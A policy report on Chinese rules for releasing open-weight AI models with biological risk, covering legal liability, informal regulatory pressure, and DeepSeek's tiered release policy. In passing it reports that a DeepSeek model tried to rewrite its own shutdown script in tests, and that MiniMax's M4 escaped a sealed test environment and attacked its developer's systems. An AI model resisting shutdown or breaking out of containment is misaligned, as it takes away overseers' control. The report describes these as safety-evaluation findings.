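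### Liability after an attack

Articles 114 and 115 of China's Criminal Law punish people who endanger the public by spreading pathogens, and Article 125 covers illegally making, trading, transporting or storing dangerous materials, including pathogens. Other articles cover preparing for terrorism and supporting terrorist groups. An attacker in China who used the Hangzhou model would face some of the country's heaviest penalties.

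The company would be much harder to convict. Under Article 25, people commit a joint crime only if they act together intentionally. Article 287-2, which covers helping with online crime, applies to those who know that others are using information networks to commit crimes. The company never met the attacker and did not know about the plan. Carelessly publishing a dangerous model is not, in itself, one of these crimes.

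A civil claim would need less, because Article 1165 of the Civil Code makes people pay for damage they cause through their own fault, and carelessness can be enough. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that addresses fault in generative AI cases. If a court judged the Hangzhou company by fault, it would have to decide what a careful developer would have done before release, such as whether it would have tested the model for biological ability and how it would have handled a bad result.

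With no statute on biological testing to apply, a court might look to non-binding documents such as TC260's Frameworks, to other companies' practice or to the scientific literature. A company that had ignored repeated official warnings about both weapons and open models would look careless, but one that had filtered its training data and tested the resulting model would have a reasonable defence, even if an attacker later got round its precautions.

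Victims would still have trouble proving that the attacker used this model and that it made a difference, since a copy on a private computer may leave no record. The damage from a serious outbreak could also exceed the company's worth. Once a potential loss is many times a company's assets, making it bigger does little more to deter the company. Fault-based liability may encourage ordinary care, but it is a poor substitute for a decision before release when one mistake could affect millions of people.

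### How far informal power fills the gap

Many people who follow Chinese technology policy would consider this search through statutes irrelevant, because Chinese regulators can summon a company, express concern and expect it to comply. Wen Yuheng's description of Framework 3.0 as a yardstick for regulators supports that view, since an official can hold a company to a document that no court would enforce.

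Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report from 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or thefts of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. The meetings were reportedly about protecting technology, and Cheung and Wang's account of them does not mention biology.

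Companies would listen to officials because they need approval for their public chatbots, and many sell to government bodies or depend on local support for land, power and computing. Officials could withhold that approval, business or support without citing a rule on weights. Beijing can almost certainly use informal pressure to stop the largest developers from releasing a model's weights.

To stop a dangerous release, officials have to know about the danger beforehand. They had 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the upload of its weights, according to the dates Cheung and Wang give. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. No general rule requires developers to test for biological risk or to show anyone the results, so even an official with full power to block a release could first learn of the danger from a foreign laboratory a month after the release.

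Informal control also works best on the companies that already get the most attention. The Hangzhou company has no hosted service for the CAC to suspend and may have no contact at the ministry. A university team that posts a design tool with a paper is even less visible, but its tool might be more useful to a trained attacker than Alibaba's latest chatbot.

The Frameworks are also hard to apply to biology. An official can use them to ask whether a company has considered weapons, but neither version 1.0 nor 2.0 specifies a level of biological ability at which a developer should withhold weights. Two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the Hangzhou model, and the company could not have predicted either. A written limit would help cautious developers know when to withhold weights and make it harder for a well-connected company to negotiate an exception.

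The sceptics are right that Beijing still has power without a rule, but they have less support if they infer that someone in the government is checking. The commerce ministry discussed limits with leading developers in 2026, and the formal draft that followed gives AI developers an automatic licence for open-source release. This suggests that in October the officials responsible for exports still valued openness more than they feared how people would use the weights.

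### Where an unseen rule could be

Not finding such a rule does not prove that none exists, but it is stronger evidence for some kinds of rule than for others. A published national law or departmental rule that made developers test models for biological risk before release would affect every leading AI company in China, so law firms, Chinese scholars and foreign analysts would have noticed it. The list of binding rules in *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026), by a partner at the Beijing law firm Han Kun, includes laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and rules on algorithms and synthetic content, the same kinds of rule that turn up elsewhere.

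The proposals by Huang and Chen, both made in 2026, are further evidence, because legal scholars seldom campaign for a ban that the state has already published. Cheung and Wang, who drew on Chinese legal scholarship and an interview with an engineer at Zhipu, found in August that tiered control of open models was still a proposal. It is reasonable to conclude that no rules of this kind existed by then.

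A limit in one of the technical lists is harder to rule out. An entry in the dual-use list, a list under Article 62 of the Biosecurity Law, or the annex to the October draft could define a technology broadly enough to include some biological models without using the word "weights". Export law was also changing quickly. In August 2026 Shenzhen's Business Development Promotion Centre told local companies that a new State Council rule had extended the reach of export controls. The ministries could finalise the new catalogue, with different definitions, at any time after the comment period ended in November.

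Unpublished instructions are the hardest to rule out. China keeps much about biosecurity and national defence secret, and a military institute or state laboratory may well have orders not to publish certain models. Such orders would be sensible, and would probably cover the institutions closest to the most dangerous data. A secret rule for commercial developers generally is less likely, because hundreds of companies would have to know about it to obey it.

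This assessment would change if a company cited a legal requirement when withholding a model, a regulator punished a developer for publishing one, or the ministries explained that their pathogen entries include software. DeepSeek decided in December to set its own safety conditions, which is consistent with Chinese law not yet having set any, though companies sometimes go further than the law requires.

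## Limits that Chinese developers set for themselves by December 2026

In December 2026 DeepSeek announced conditions under which it would keep a model's weights private. It will test for four dangers, one of which is chemical and biological risk. No Chinese law required the company to do this. Chinese developers had made their first joint promises about AI safety two years earlier, but those had much less to do with open release.

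### From joint promises to red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for safety, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how they manage risk, and support research on the dangers of advanced AI. The commitments set no level of ability at which a company had to stop, so a company could keep all of them and still publish any model.

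The same month, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a way to set such levels. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), they drew a "red line" at extreme risks and a "yellow line" before it, as an early warning that a system was becoming dangerous. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while a model above it would face stricter tests and safety procedures. They meant the proposal to extend policies such as Anthropic's, which tie a company's safeguards to what its models can do. They said scientists would first have to agree on the risks and on where to put the lines.

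In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI built these lines into their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework), which is separate from TC260's Framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the two organizations hoped that other developers would adopt the Shanghai framework. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's further development or public release.

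One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This is hard to apply on its own, because a developer would have to decide how much the barriers must fall before the line is crossed. The framework pairs the red line with two sets of test questions, WMDP-Biology and LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench covers research tasks such as interpreting protocols and DNA sequences. Like other such tests, both measure what a model knows, not how much it would help someone in practice.

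The laboratory tested models against the framework that summer and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that none had crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas. It could not rule out that most of the leading models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The yellow zone matters more for open models than for chatbots, because developers of open models can add fewer protections.

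Concordia AI addressed open models specifically in November 2026, this time with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2. Five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A developer that has to make release decisions can help keep such guidance practical, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping it mild. Z.ai had some experience with such decisions, having briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

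### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek went further and set rules for its own releases. On 3 December it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The fullest account of the policy is an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

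#### Two channels and three questions

DeepSeek will assess its downloadable weights and its hosted service separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each also needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website does not automatically qualify for download.

In each risk area, DeepSeek's testers ask first what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question reflects the company's view that being able to deceive people is different from being inclined to. This distinction is sensible for loss of control but less useful for biological misuse, where the intention comes from the user, who can also retrain a reluctant model.

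The answer to the third question depends heavily on the channel. DeepSeek will therefore test every model it plans to publish, in all four risk areas, without the filters on its servers. DeepSeek recently had Concordia AI evaluate its V4-Pro model. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test from that evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. That test was about loss of control, but filters could make a similar difference to answers about pathogens.

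Testing a model without filters leaves its trained refusals in place. None of the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions also testing a version retrained to comply, as OpenAI did with its open models in 2025.

#### The three tiers

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models. It compares the model first with the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models, and then with a frontier set of the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

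A model in L1, the lowest tier, is weaker than the strongest open model in that risk area. DeepSeek may publish its weights once it passes the ordinary safety assessment.

A model reaches L2 if it equals or beats the strongest open model but falls short of the frontier set. DeepSeek must then carry out a red-line analysis to assess how close the model comes to an unacceptable level of risk. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must finish the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must explicitly approve the release.

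An L3 model equals or beats the frontier set. DeepSeek may publish the model's weights only if the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the records must be written and traceable.

DeepSeek draws on the categories in the second edition of the Shanghai framework to define its red lines. The company has set no fixed numerical limits, so assessors use expert judgement to decide whether a model is near a red line.

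TechNode points out that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area rather than by a model's overall ranking. A model with mediocre scores in mathematics and programming could therefore be placed in L3 if it were exceptionally good at biology. This approach suits biological weapons risk, which depends on specialised knowledge. However, DeepSeek groups chemistry with biology, so assessors who averaged the two could miss a model that was weak in one and outstanding in the other.

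#### What the assessors record

For each type of harm, DeepSeek's assessors estimate its severity and likelihood, and record how uncertain they are and why. They also record how much the model adds to existing risk, both by itself and together with earlier releases. Including earlier releases guards against a gradual build-up of risk, but the company has not explained how large the combined increase would have to be to stop a release.

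If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. Its options, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), are to pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous abilities. Removal would be the most attractive option for a company committed to open weights, but it is the least dependable in biology because retraining can restore the knowledge.

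#### The ethics committee

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee supervises the whole policy and must approve any open-weight release in L2 or L3. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

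Most of those teams would have an interest in a successful launch. DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest at an earlier stage by requiring the people who run safety evaluations to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need. It would almost certainly need them for a biological question, since none of the listed teams is likely to include someone who has worked with dangerous pathogens.

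#### Safeguards before and after release

DeepSeek plans to build some protection into its models by checking where training data comes from, filtering it, and then training on carefully labelled examples of good behaviour. It also adds filters to its hosted service. The data measures are the most relevant to open weights, and they resemble TC260's advice to leave sensitive weapons data out of training. However, 程 does not report which biological material DeepSeek filters out.

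Each open model will also come with a model card, a standard description of the model, which must now state that DeepSeek has evaluated it under the policy. The card names the risk areas covered, summarises the results, including any from outside testers, and explains the decision to release. This would be an improvement for biology in particular, since outsiders could at least see whether DeepSeek had tested for biological risks.

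The licence and terms of use are supposed to prohibit the harms in all four areas. But ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep using the MIT licence, which prohibits none of them. DeepSeek could publish separate terms alongside the licence, but it would have to make clear which governs a downloaded copy.

After release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about its models and accept reports of problems.

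### How the tiers would work for three invented models

Suppose DeepSeek could score a model's dangerous ability in biology from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented, and real assessors would also have to weigh evidence that does not fit into one score. The strongest open model scores 60 and the frontier reference is 80. DeepSeek has three candidates ready.

| Candidate's invented score | Tier for biology | What must happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
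|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment, with tests run without the hosted service's filters |
| 70 | L2 | DeepSeek completes a red-line analysis and the tests without filters, applies its safeguards strictly and considers a staged release; the ethics committee approves |
| 82 | L3 | The red-line analysis shows a safety margin, DeepSeek records it internally, and the ethics committee approves; otherwise the weights stay private |

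A candidate that scored exactly 60 would fall into L2, and one that scored exactly 80 into L3, because matching a reference counts as reaching it.

Biology is only one of the four areas, so the first candidate may be harder to publish than it looks. If it also outperformed the frontier models at hacking, it would be in L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek would need a recorded safety margin in that area before it could release the weights.

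If DeepSeek could not publish the third candidate's weights, it could still offer the model on its website. That would need a separate approval, in which the company could count its filters and account checks as safeguards. People who wanted to run a model on their own machines would have to settle for the second candidate or another open model.

### When the threshold moves

If a rival releases an open model that scores 75 the day before DeepSeek's committee meets, the candidate that scored 70 becomes weaker than the strongest open model and drops from L2 to L1. It then no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although its ability to help an attacker hasn't changed.

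There is a reasonable argument for this. Anyone who wants help with a pathogen can now download the rival's stronger model, so keeping DeepSeek's model private would protect very few people. DeepSeek would also lose users, perhaps to a company that tests less. This argument judges a release by its marginal risk, which works fairly well when the two models are close substitutes.

Models are not always close substitutes, though. DeepSeek's might run on cheaper hardware, be easier to retrain, or be better at the one step where a particular attacker is stuck. A single comparison of scores would not show these differences. The margin of error in biology tests could also be larger than the gap between the two models' scores.

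DeepSeek's own releases can also raise the threshold. If the committee approves the candidate with a score of 70, that model becomes the strongest one available for download, and a later model scoring 69 would be in L1. Because the open reference rarely falls, a model that would once have needed the committee's approval becomes an ordinary one over several releases. The assessors could use their record of cumulative risk to catch this drift, but only if they have the authority to move an L1 model to a higher tier on that basis.

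The frontier reference has a different problem. If an American company launches a closed model that scores 90, DeepSeek's candidate with a score of 82 moves from L3 to L2 and no longer needs a recorded safety margin. The argument about substitutes does not justify that change, because an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring cannot download the American model and would find DeepSeek's weights as useful as before. The candidate would still need a red-line analysis.

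One likely source of error would make DeepSeek too cautious. DeepSeek can test its own candidates without filters, but it has to reach closed models through their developers' services, which may refuse dangerous questions. Unless it adjusts for refusals, it will underestimate the frontier models' ability in biology, and its own candidates will reach L3 sooner than they should.

A fixed limit would avoid most of these problems. DeepSeek's red lines are already similar, in that they do not depend on what rivals release, but the company requires the analysis only at L2 and above. Requiring it for every model that scored well in biology would take some time and expert work, but it would ensure that someone checked whether a model was dangerous even when a more dangerous one was already available.

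#### Who can check the decision

DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. Readers of a model card would learn the company's conclusion and its main reasons, but they might not be able to tell whether the margin was wide or narrow. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed explanation of what a model can and cannot do with a pathogen could help an attacker. A company could instead show the full analysis to a few trusted outsiders.

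No outside body enforces the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. That conflict would be sharpest in L3, where DeepSeek would have a model good enough to embarrass its American rivals, and nearly all the people deciding whether to publish it would be DeepSeek employees. 程 also questions whether DeepSeek can keep up its tests without filters and how anyone will quantify the safety margin.

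Once the weights are public, independent researchers can test them and compare the results with the model card. This gives a company some reason to be honest, because hiding a serious problem would risk its reputation, but the weights would already be out when the problem was found. An outside evaluation before release would be more useful. Concordia AI published its assessment of V4-Pro on 25 November, more than three months after the date in that version's name, 0813. Concordia AI was also paid for the evaluation and helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, so its assessment is better than no check but not fully independent.

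### Why DeepSeek stays open

DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same document, citing faster research, economic innovation, outside scrutiny and local control of data as benefits.

The company also argues that defenders can adapt an open model to their own needs, which adds to the protection that closed systems offer and makes everyone less dependent on any one supplier. This is persuasive for hacking, where a company can use a model to find flaws in its own software and fix them the same day. Biological defence is slower, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. A model may help researchers design a vaccine, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people.

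DeepSeek leaves out the commercial benefits of open release, some of which it would lose each time it kept a model private. Its tiers are a compromise that leaves most releases unaffected. A developer behind the strongest open model is little affected by these rules, and one slightly ahead has extra work. Only a Chinese model that had caught up with the best closed models in a dangerous area would face a presumption against release.

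### MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, restricted a model it had already built, M4, which it launched in early December. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. The company considers M4 the most capable Chinese or open-source model on most of the tasks it examined, including coding and specialised knowledge.

MiniMax limited some of M4's abilities in the public version, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. The company will offer those abilities separately to a small number of research institutions in China that meet its compliance requirements.

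The findings MiniMax disclosed were about codebreaking and hacking, and the company did not list biology among its reasons for the restrictions. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined several flaws to escape from a sealed test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

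The same arrangement could work for biology. A company could publish a general model with weaker virology skills and give the full version to vaccine institutes it had vetted. Making the public version truly weaker would be difficult, since users may be able to undo a restriction that relies only on training the model to refuse.

Ma also writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reportedly disclosed new safety restrictions to curb misuse, but does not describe them or link them to biology. They may be changes to hosted services, changes to terms of use, or decisions about releasing weights, and each would affect someone who wants to run a model privately very differently. Alibaba, at least, was still releasing weights in the first days of December, when it published those of a 35-billion-parameter model from its new Qwen4 series, according to TechNode.

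| Company | What it announced or did | Was biology a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests and three tiers for future open-weight releases | Yes, together with chemistry, as one of four risks |
| MiniMax | Limited some of M4's abilities in the public version | No; the disclosed findings concern codebreaking and hacking |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot | New restrictions on misuse, without published details in Ma's account | No stated link |

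### Whether regulators prompted these steps

No public record shows that Chinese officials told these companies to act. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that the tighter rules were "self-initiated". *Global Times* had reason to present them that way, since its article cites them as evidence that Chinese companies behave responsibly, but no other account contradicts Liu.

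The companies had other reasons to adopt safety policies. 刘 places DeepSeek's policy alongside announcements that American rivals had made in the preceding weeks. OpenAI had disclosed that it paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. A Chinese developer hoping to be taken seriously abroad would not have wanted to be the only one without a safety policy.

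European law may have had a more direct influence. "Systemic risk" is a term from the European Union (EU)'s AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, except that the code's weapons category also includes radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek has not publicly said that it wrote the policy with Europe in mind, but the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

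The signs of Chinese influence are weaker. The name of DeepSeek's committee matches the kind of body that China's ethics review rules require for sensitive AI research, so the company may have expanded the role of a committee that the law already required. TC260 had also warned in September, in Framework 3.0, that users can strip the safeguards from open models, a problem that DeepSeek's tests without filters address.

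The October draft of the export catalogue, which would limit exports of AI with certain hacking abilities, may plausibly have influenced MiniMax. The company limited M4's public version after finding strong hacking abilities, and it offers the restricted abilities only to institutions inside China. A company preparing for the new catalogue might take these steps, but MiniMax may equally have acted out of alarm after its own model broke into its servers.
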